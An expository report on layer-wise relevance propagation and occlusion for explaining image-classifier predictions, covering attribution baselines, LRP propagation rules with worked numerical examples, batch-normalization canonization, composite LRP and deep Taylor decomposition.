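# Layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion: how two ways of explaining a single prediction work, and where they disagree

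## What a local attribution map claims

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and occlusion are methods for explaining why a neural network put a particular image in a particular class. LRP passes the network's output score backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share of it. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how much the score changes. Both produce an attribution map, a set of scores for a single prediction, with one score per pixel or patch of pixels. People usually draw it as a heatmap, often with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones.

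People want attribution maps because a network can be accurate for bad reasons. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that high measured accuracy may rest on artifacts in the data. In medicine or self-driving cars, somebody has to make sure that it doesn't. But two methods can give quite different maps of the same prediction, and it is hard to compare them without knowing what the number on a pixel is supposed to mean.

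### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. These pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the result. In image networks that function is very often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). Without a nonlinear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to one large weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

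Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network with m layers as one nested formula:

f(x) = Wᵐ φ( Wᵐ⁻¹ φ( … φ(W¹x + b¹) … ) + bᵐ⁻¹ ) + bᵐ

Here x is the image, each W is a layer's table of weights, each b its biases, and φ the nonlinear function. Convolutional layers fit the same formula. They slide a small set of weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position, which gives a grid of values called a feature map. Pooling layers then shrink these grids. Average pooling is also a weighted sum, with equal weights, but max-pooling is not linear because it keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

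The last layer gives one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits S into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman describe an early example in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Their network has five convolutional layers, then fully connected ones (where every neuron receives every value from the layer before), and ends in 1,000 logits, one per class. They trained it on 1.2 million images.

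Explanations usually target the logit rather than the probability. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the probability of "boat" can go up merely because the logit for "car" went down. Simonyan and his co-authors maximised the logit for this reason when they generated artificial images of a class. When they tried maximising the probability instead, the results were visually weaker.

### Sensitivity, removal and share

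An explanation is local when it concerns one input and one output. A map for one photograph of a boat explains the network's output for that photograph, not how the network recognises boats in general. The map also depends on the chosen class, so a picture of a dog beside a cat has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". Montavon and his co-authors define an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to the decision for a given example.

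"Contributed" is ambiguous here. It can refer to how much the logit changes with a tiny change in the pixel (sensitivity), or how much it changes when the pixel is removed. It can also refer to the pixel's share of the logit when the whole logit is divided among all the pixels.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with an example about money. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

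C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10. An extra dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, whatever the investor already owns. Suppose she put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second, so ranking the investments by share reverses their ranking by sensitivity. (The paper mistakenly prints the second share as $1,000, which doesn't add up to its own total.) She needs the sensitivities to decide where to put her next dollar, and the shares to see where the $115,000 comes from.

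The same thing happens with pixels in the linear classifier described in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), where the output is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. A pixel's share is that product, x·w, so a pixel with value zero has a share of zero however large its weight is. A pixel's sensitivity is w² or |w|, depending on the variant, and doesn't depend on the pixel's value. Using a car detector as an example, Montavon and colleagues explain that sensitivity shows what makes an image more or less a car, while the shares show what makes it a car.

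In the investment model, the effect of removing an input equals its share, because the model only adds. Removing the first investment lowers the prediction by $105,000, which is exactly its share. The two differ for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). The output is 1, and setting either input to zero lowers it to 0, so each removal has an effect of 1 and the two effects add up to twice the output. Shares must add up to 1, and since the inputs play identical roles, the natural division is one half each. The removal effects and the shares both describe the function correctly.

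(A warning about vocabulary: Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. In this report "local" always means one input and one output.)

### The methods that serve as comparisons

Removal and share both depend on what it means for a pixel to be absent. A baseline is a complete reference input that represents this absence. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, an example drawn from the training set, or a structured reference such as a blurred image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) compare using a baseline to the way people assign blame to a cause by imagining the case without it. For object recognition they use a black image, and they advise checking that the network's score for the baseline is close to zero.

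The simplest comparison method is the gradient, the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel value. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all pixels in a single backward pass by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. A gradient map shows how sensitive the logit is to small changes in each pixel, so it can be zero even for an input that accounted for the whole output. In a one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0.

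Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. In the investment model, this gives the shares, $105,000 and $10,000. Montavon and colleagues show that the products also add up to the logit for deep ReLU networks without biases.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the single derivative with an average. The image changes gradually from the baseline x′ to the actual input x along a straight line, and the method averages the derivative over that path:

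IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average derivative is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. This equals the full change in the output, because the scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness, or conservation in the LRP literature. The scores still depend on the baseline. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey get (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only the second input changes between (1, 0) and (1, 1).

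The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. If features are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders. These values also add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, but they need not equal integrated gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, while Shapley attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to compute, so in practice people sample a few of them.

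Guided backpropagation is a modified backward pass that Springenberg and colleagues proposed in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). The ordinary gradient is zeroed at any ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also zeroes any negative value that reaches a ReLU in the backward pass, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The results are not derivatives of the logit, and they do not add up to it.

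Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2016) computes its map at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. It takes the gradient of the logit with respect to that layer's feature maps, averages the gradient over each map to get one weight per map, and adds up the weighted maps. It then sets negative values to zero and stretches the coarse grid over the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched grid by a guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

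Occlusion itself goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and measures the effect of removal directly.

### Signs, and how alike two maps are

Most of these methods give each pixel three scores, one for each colour channel, which then have to be combined. Montavon and colleagues sum the three, while Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. If the channels score +3, −2 and −1, the pixel gets 0 under the first convention and 3 under the second, so the choice can visibly change the map.

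A signed map shows which pixels raise the logit and which lower it, while an absolute-value map shows only how strongly each pixel affects it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) scales its maps from −1 to 1, then draws them both ways and calls the signed version "diverging". "Saliency map" is an older name for an attribution map.

The distinction also matters for Spearman's rank correlation, the most common measure of how alike two maps are. It ranks each map's pixels by score and calculates the ordinary correlation of the ranks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) writes this as the covariance of the ranks R(A) and R(B) divided by the product of their standard deviations. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. A map and its exact negative have a rank correlation of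 −1 if the signs are kept, but 1 if absolute values are taken first, so a reported rank correlation is hard to interpret without knowing whether the signs were kept. Every pixel also counts equally, so the order of thousands of faint background pixels can outweigh the order of the few strong ones.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps as images. A small window moves over both maps, and at each position SSIM multiplies two terms. The first measures how close the average values in the two windows are. The second is twice the covariance of the windows divided by the sum of their variances, and it is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places with the same contrast. Small constants keep the divisions stable. The final score is the average over all positions, and identical maps score 1. Because SSIM compares neighbourhoods, it detects shared outlines, which rank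 correlation misses because it ignores where pixels lie.

Adebayo and colleagues used both measures, along with a correlation of edge directions. Rank correlation on absolute values is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports it alongside the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves rather than their order.

### Why a map has no answer key

Measures like these can only compare maps with each other, because the true map is normally unknown. This is partly because, as Wang and colleagues note, there is one prediction and as many unknown scores as there are features, so infinitely many maps fit. Completeness adds only one equation, which constrains the sum of the scores. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is one condition on 50,176 pixel scores.

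Human judgment is a poor way to check an attribution map. An outline that a person draws around the object shows where the object is, which may not be what the network relied on. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, which may well have helped the network classify the image. Ancona and colleagues warn that people also tend to prefer maps that match their expectations. This can lead them to underrate a method that reflects the network more closely.

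One way to test an attribution map is to delete the high-scoring pixels and measure how far the logit falls. But the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the logit may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that would separate the artifacts of altering an image from faults in the model or the attribution method.

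Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog beside a book. The network VGG-16 classifies the photograph as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The network may have used the book, or Grad-CAM may have put the scores in the wrong place, and we cannot tell which from the two heatmaps.

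## Layer-wise relevance propagation, step by step

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by a set of constraints based on the properties a map ought to have, because there is no true map to aim at. Any procedure that satisfies the constraints counts as LRP, so LRP is a family of methods. Two people can both run it correctly on the same network and photograph and still disagree about whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

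### The conservation constraint

In LRP, every neuron has a score called its relevance. The relevance of the output neuron is the number that the map explains, normally the logit. In every layer below, the relevances of all the neurons must add up to that same number:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l+1) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l) = … = Σ R (pixels)

A positive relevance means evidence for the class and a negative one means evidence against it.

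Because conservation fixes only the sum of the scores, it permits absurd maps. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample, a linear classifier whose output is a bias b plus one contribution c_d from each input d. They first share out the output by the size of the contributions, ignoring their signs:

R_d = f(x) · |c_d| / Σ|c|

Suppose the bias is zero and two inputs contribute 3 and −1, so the output is 2. The formula gives them scores of 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, as they should, but the input that lowered the output has a positive score. Under this formula, every input's score has the same sign as the output. The alternative that Bach and colleagues prefer gives each input its own contribution plus an equal part of the bias, R_d = c_d + b/V for V inputs. Here the scores are 3 and −1, which also add up to 2. Conservation therefore doesn't determine a unique set of scores or guarantee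 that the scores are sensible.

To tie relevance more closely to the network's computation, Bach and colleagues have LRP send a message backwards along every connection, from a neuron j to each neuron i that feeds it. The messages leaving neuron j must add up to its relevance, and the relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages it receives. Total relevance stays constant from layer to layer because the messages leaving one layer are the same ones that arrive at the next.

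They also mention an optional condition on the order of the messages. If a neuron has positive relevance and a positive total input, then an input with a larger positive contribution should receive at least as large a message as one with a smaller positive contribution. Even with this condition, the exact size of each message isn't determined, and the propagation rules set it in different ways.

### The basic rule, on a network small enough to do by hand

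The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to what its inputs contributed in the forward pass:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ and zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation (the output value) of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to neuron j. An inactive neuron has an activation of zero, so it receives no relevance. ReLU needs no rule of its own because, as Bach and colleagues point out, the nonlinear function affects how much relevance a neuron has but not how the rule divides it.

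Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2·x₁ − 0.5·x₂) = 1

f = h₁ − h₂ = 2

The output neuron starts with a relevance of 2. Its inputs h₁ and h₂ contributed 3 and −1, which add up to 2, so h₁ gets (3/2)·2 = 3 and h₂ gets (−1/2)·2 = −1.

In the next step, h₁ has a relevance of 3. Its inputs contributed 1 and 2, so x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 2. h₂ has a relevance of −1, and its inputs contributed 2 and −1, which add up to 1. So x₁ receives (2/1)·(−1) = −2 and x₂ receives (−1/1)·(−1) = 1.

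Adding up the messages gives x₁ a score of 1 − 2 = −1 and x₂ a score of 2 + 1 = 3. The total is 2, as in every layer. The score for x₁ is negative because x₁ raises h₂, which lowers the output, more than it raises h₁. The score for x₂ is higher because x₂ lowers h₂.

The signs come from what Bach and colleagues call sign switching. If an input's contribution to a neuron has the opposite sign to the neuron's total, the input gets a message with the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance. So x₂ got a positive message from h₂, whose relevance is negative.

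Bach and colleagues used this rule on handwritten digits, with a network of three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each. They rescaled the pixels to run from −1 for white to 1 for black. A blank pixel then has a nonzero value, so it can receive relevance. For a "4", the blank gap at the top got strong positive relevance for the class "4" and negative relevance for "9", since a nine would have a stroke there. For a "3", the missing connections on the left counted in favour of "3" and against "8". When they inverted the high-scoring background pixels of threes, the score for "3" fell quickly and the network began to classify them as eights.

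### Small denominators and the ε-rule

LRP-0 divides by a neuron's total input, which makes it unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contributed 10 and −9.9. The total is 0.1, so LRP-0 sends messages of 100 and −99. These add up to 1, but they are huge, and a small change in either contribution would change them drastically. In a deep network, this produces a noisy map.

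LRP-ε adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the total so that it always moves the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the two messages shrink to about 9.1 and −9. They add up to 0.09, so 91% of the neuron's relevance is lost. A neuron whose total input was 100 would lose only 1%. Without a bias, the lost fraction is ε/(|zⱼ| + ε), so the rule mostly suppresses neurons whose inputs were weak or cancelled each other out.

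In the small network with ε = 1, the output's denominator becomes 3, so h₁ gets (3/3)·2 = 2 and h₂ gets (−1/3)·2 = −2/3. From h₁, with a denominator of 4, x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 1. From h₂, with a denominator of 2, x₁ gets −2/3 and x₂ gets 1/3. The final scores are −1/6 for x₁ and 4/3 for x₂.

These add up to 7/6, so the rule has absorbed 5/6 of the output of 2. The first input's relevance is still negative, but only just, because h₂ had the smaller total input and so lost a larger fraction of its relevance than h₁ did.

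The effect of ε depends on the size of the activations, so it is hard to recommend a general value. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, a 2020 evaluation on a network that answers questions about images, uses 0.001. Bach and colleagues left ε out for their digits because relevance leaked away with it, particularly when they explained a class other than the digit's own.

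*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compared ε values of 0.01, 1 and 100 on photographs by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with random colours and measuring how fast the class score fell. The maps with ε = 1 did better than those with ε = 0.01, although they conserve less relevance. Exact conservation doesn't by itself make a map better at finding the pixels that matter to the output.

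### Separating positive and negative contributions

Another way to avoid near-cancellation is never to add positive and negative contributions together. LRP-αβ divides relevance among the positive contributions and among the negative ones separately, then combines the results:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻ ) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The superscripts keep only the positive or only the negative part of each contribution. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs that raised a neuron together receive twice its relevance, and the inputs that lowered it together receive −1 times its relevance. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* recommends these values because they produce sharp heatmaps that can still show evidence against the class.

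(Papers differ in how they write this rule. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1, so their β = −1 is the β = 1 of the formula above.)

The condition α − β = 1 keeps the total constant only if a neuron has contributions of both signs. In the small network, h₁ has no negative contributions, so its second fraction is 0/0. If a program treats that fraction as zero, with α = 2 the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received. An implementation has to handle such neurons separately to conserve the total.

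Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative part altogether. For non-negative activations this gives the z⁺-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ ) · Rⱼ

Excitation Backprop, a method from another research group, uses the same rule. In the small network, h₂ lowered the output, so it gets no relevance and h₁ gets the full 2. x₁ contributed 1 to h₁ and x₂ contributed 2, so x₁ gets a relevance of 2/3 and x₂ gets 4/3.

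The total is 2 again, but x₁'s score has changed from −1 under LRP-0 to 2/3. Both results meet the constraints of Bach and colleagues. LRP-0 counts x₁'s effect through both hidden neurons, while the z⁺-rule discards the route through h₂, where x₁ lowered the logit. If the logit is positive, a map that uses the z⁺-rule throughout has no negative scores. We therefore can't infer from the absence of blue in such a heatmap whether the image contained evidence against the class.

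Discarding cancellations can also give relevance to an input that has no effect. Sarpong and Commey note that under some LRP rules a "dummy" input, one on which the function doesn't depend, can receive a nonzero score. A simple case is

f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁)

The two copies of ReLU(x₁) cancel, so x₁ never affects the output. At x = (1, 1), LRP-0 gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. The z⁺-rule leaves out the subtracted copy and gives each input a score of one half. A related weakness is that the z⁺-rule tends to produce nearly the same map whichever class it explains.

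The sign of the logit also matters. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that LRP-αβ assumes positive activations, but a logit can be negative. Suppose two neurons contribute 1 and −3 to a logit of −2. LRP-0 assigns them relevances of 1 and −3. The z⁺-rule assigns the entire −2 to the neuron that contributed 1, so the only evidence for the class appears as evidence against it, and this error carries down to the pixels.

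LRP-γ is a compromise between LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule. It keeps the negative contributions but enlarges the positive weights:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

As Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, the rule treats positive and negative contributions equally when γ = 0 and approaches LRP-α1β0 as γ grows without limit. For values in between, the enlarged positive contributions keep an active neuron's denominator away from zero, which reduces noise. The total relevance stays the same apart from the effect of biases.

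In the small network, γ = 1 gives the scores 4/15 and 26/15. The score for x₁ is negative when γ is below ½, zero at ½ and positive above it. Its sign therefore depends on a setting that the user chooses, and nothing in the network determines which value is right.

### The first layer

The z⁺-rule and LRP-γ are meant for layers whose inputs are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. But pixel values can be negative, because programs often subtract an average value from the image first. LRP-0 also can't give any relevance to a pixel whose value is exactly zero, even if its darkness mattered.

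The zᴮ-rule handles pixels by using the lowest and highest values they can take, lᵢ and hᵢ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

For a positive weight, the numerator is (xᵢ − lᵢ)·wᵢⱼ, the weight times the pixel's distance above its minimum. For a negative weight, it is (hᵢ − xᵢ)·|wᵢⱼ|, the weight's size times the pixel's distance below its maximum. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance from a neuron that a bright pixel would have inhibited. The numerators are never negative, so every message has the same sign as the relevance of the neuron it comes from, and the shares add up to one.

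The w²-rule is an alternative for inputs without fixed limits. It distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. Both rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives rules for sharing relevance from approximations of single neurons.

The flat rule is simpler still and gives every input of a neuron an equal share of its relevance. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend it for showing which region of the image a neuron responds to, rather than which pixels in that region mattered. The resulting map is coarser. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't suit fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole layer below and equal shares would erase all information about location.

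### Biases, pooling and batch normalization

A real neuron also has a bias, which belongs to no pixel. If zⱼ includes the bias bⱼ, Bach and colleagues show that the messages under LRP-0 add up to

Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

If the inputs contribute 3 and the bias is 1, the total is 4 and the bias absorbs a quarter of the neuron's relevance. With a bias of −1, the total is 2, so the inputs receive one and a half times the neuron's relevance. A bias can therefore add relevance as well as remove it. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the difference over the inputs if exact conservation matters. Other formulations, such as the one in *EVO-LRP* (2025), leave the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs receive all the relevance. Knowing which version a program uses helps in interpreting the sum of a map.

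Samek and colleagues describe the usual treatment of max-pooling as winner-take-all, meaning that the neuron with the largest value in its neighbourhood gets all the relevance. Bach and colleagues arrive at the same rule through generalized means, where each input's share is its value raised to a power p, divided by the sum of all the inputs' values raised to p. For inputs of 2 and 1, the larger input gets 2/3 of the relevance at p = 1 and 16/17 at p = 4, and its share approaches one as p grows without limit. The rules for ordinary layers apply directly to average pooling because it is linear.

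Batch normalization takes more work. It is a layer that rescales activations to make training more stable. During training the scaling depends on the current batch of images, but afterwards it is fixed, and the layer only multiplies each value by a constant and adds another. A program can merge these constants into a neighbouring layer without changing the network's output. If normalization follows a linear layer with weights w and bias b, the merged layer has

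w_new = s·w and b_new = s·(b − μ) + t

where μ is the stored mean, s is the learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation (with a small constant for stability), and t is the learned shift.

Merging the layers can change the map even though it leaves the function the same. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a linear neuron, and a normalization layer then adds 1, giving 3. Suppose also that the relevance is 3 and that the bias counts as a contribution. If we apply the z⁺-rule to each layer separately, the normalization layer assigns 1 to its shift and passes back 2, all of which goes to the first input. If we merge the layers first, the positive contributions are 3 from the first input and 1 from the bias, so the first input gets ¾ of 3, or 2.25.

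Pahde and colleagues describe this as a failure of implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. Their remedy is to rewrite a network into a standard form before running LRP, which they call canonization. How hard this is depends on the order of the layers:

- In VGG and ResNet, two common families of image networks, normalization directly follows a convolution, and the formula above is enough.
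- Where normalization comes just before a convolution, the program can merge it forwards. If the convolution pads the edges of the image with zeros, though, the new bias has to vary with position, which a standard convolution can't do.
- DenseNet feeds the output of each block to all later blocks and puts a ReLU between normalization and convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalization and the ReLU, replacing the ReLU with a version whose threshold isn't zero, and then merge the normalization with the convolution.

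*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also merges the layers, whether normalization comes before or after the activation function. Pahde and colleagues found that canonization generally improved explanations in the networks they tested, though how much depended on which aspect of quality they measured. Merging gives everyone the same form of the network to start from, but it doesn't prove that this form is the only correct description of the function.

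Binder and colleagues dealt with an older kind of normalization, which divides a neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with its neighbours' activations. This quantity changes with the image, so the division can't be merged into a fixed layer. They approximated it by a sum, in which active neighbours can receive relevance of the opposite sign because they suppressed the neuron. This gave better maps than ignoring the normalization for the ε-rule with ε set to 0.01 or 1, but made little difference or was slightly worse in the other settings.

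### Composite LRP

Early applications of LRP used the same rule in every layer. In a ReLU network without biases, using only LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input. The map is therefore subject to gradient shattering, where the gradient of a deep network can vary erratically between nearly identical images. Using only LRP-αβ gives cleaner maps, but they distinguish poorly between classes. Composite LRP is meant to avoid both problems by using different rules in different parts of the network.

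Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a way of assigning rules to layers that had become common by 2019. The fully connected layers near the output use LRP-0 or LRP-ε with a small constant. The convolutional layers use LRP-αβ, usually with α = 1 or 2. The input layer, and sometimes a few layers above it, uses the flat rule, with the zᴮ-rule as an alternative at the input.

Samek and colleagues explain the choice of rule by what happens in each part of the network. The last few layers compute a fairly simple function of their inputs, so LRP-0 can follow it closely without much noise, and a small ε removes weak contributions. Keeping negative relevance there also preserves the difference between neurons that support the class and those that oppose it. In the lower layers, a long stack of convolutions makes it hard to identify the positive or negative effect of a single pixel. LRP-γ and LRP-αβ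 can favor positive contributions there, which spreads relevance over groups of pixels that act together. The input layer needs its own rule because of the range of pixel values.

In the small network, LRP-0 at the output gives h₁ a relevance of 3 and h₂ a relevance of −1, as before. The z⁺-rule in the layer below then passes 1 from h₁ to x₁ and 2 to x₂. Only x₁ contributed positively to h₂, so it also receives the whole −1 and ends up with a relevance of zero. The following table compares this result with those from using a single rule throughout.

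| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Sum over inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2 | −2/3 | −1/6 | 4/3 | 7/6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 12/5 | −2/5 | 4/15 | 26/15 | 2 |
| z⁺-rule | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| LRP-0, then z⁺-rule | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All five give x₂ a higher score than x₁. The score for x₁ is negative, zero or positive, depending on how each one treats the effect of x₁ through h₂.

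To test composite LRP, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of a map's positive relevance fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. They used a VGG-16 network on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a smaller network on about 10,000 photographs from another collection, PASCAL VOC. To check that the networks relied mainly on the objects, they first covered either the object or its surroundings with average colours, and found that covering the object lowered the logit more. Composite LRP placed relevance on the objects and separated classes better than earlier variants did.

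That supports the composite pattern for this kind of network, but the pattern doesn't always work best. Samek and colleagues used the z⁺-rule throughout the image-processing part of a question-answering network because it had outperformed a composite of LRP-αβ and LRP-ε in the CLEVR-XAI evaluation. Yet Binder and colleagues, who also used one rule throughout, found that β = 0 gave the worst maps of their settings on photographs. For language models, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that LRP-ε has worked well, while LRP-αβ and LRP-γ are better suited to the convolutional layers of image networks.

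*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the need to adjust γ, ε, α and β, or to mix rules for each dataset, as the main weakness of these variants. Samek and colleagues see it partly as an advantage, since users can tune the rules whenever they have an objective measure of quality. Pahde and colleagues do this tuning systematically, and *EVO-LRP* uses an evolutionary search. But measures of quality can conflict, as Pahde and colleagues point out, so a tuned map partly reflects the chosen measure. For a new ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest trying LRP-α1β0 in every hidden layer as a default, because it has no settings to adjust. Given what that rule does to negative evidence, I would use it only as a convenient starting point.

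### What it costs

LRP needs one forward pass, which computes and stores the activations, and one backward pass, which distributes the relevance. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Explaining a second class for the same image requires only another backward pass, because the activations haven't changed. According to Samek and colleagues, fast implementations on graphics processors can produce hundreds of explanations per second.

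Existing software for computing gradients can do much of the computation for layer-wise relevance propagation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows how to obtain LRP-α1β0 by changing the function that a layer computes, so that a modified gradient × input gives the relevance shares that this rule assigns.

LRP is faster than occlusion, but it requires the network's weights and activations, and a suitable rule for every type of layer. Occlusion runs the network again for each covered region and needs only the outputs. In their question-answering experiment, Samek and colleagues computed occlusion scores for the words of the questions but not for the images, because of the computation required.

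## Where the propagation rules come from, and how attention layers get theirs

Conservation permits many rules, and a good-looking heatmap is a weak reason for preferring one of them. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, thought that the choice of rules had so far been "mainly heuristic" and tried to derive them instead. Their theory starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at some nearby point x̃ plus its derivatives there times the distances moved:

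f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

A root point is a point x̃ where f is zero. At a root point, the first term vanishes, and the remaining terms add up to roughly the whole output. Each remaining term belongs to one input, so it can serve as that input's score. For an image classifier, a good root point is an image that resembles the original but lacks the object. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building and a copy in which the building is blurred. The two images differ only at the building, so only the building's pixels can get a nonzero score.

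This rarely works for a whole deep network. The search for the nearest root is slow and may fail, and the root may differ from the image only by a faint, meaningless pattern. The derivatives of deep networks are also noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the neurons that feed it, expands that function around a root chosen for that neuron, and passes the resulting terms down as the relevances of the layer below.

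### Deriving the z⁺-rule

Take an active ReLU neuron with weights w and a bias b that is zero or negative, and suppose that its relevance equals its activation:

R = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ + b)

The neuron switches off wherever the weighted sum reaches zero, so it has infinitely many roots. To pick one, Montavon and colleagues start at the actual input and move in a straight line, along some direction v, until the neuron is off:

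x̃ = x − t·v, with t = R / Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Along the way, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is always wᵢ. The score of input i is therefore wᵢ·(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), which works out as

Rᵢ = ( wᵢvᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ ) · R

The scores add up to R whatever the direction, so conservation is automatic.

The z⁺-rule comes from shrinking every input with a positive weight by the same fraction and leaving the others unchanged, so vᵢ = xᵢ where the weight is positive and vᵢ = 0 elsewhere. Substituting this into the formula gives input i the share xᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ⁺.

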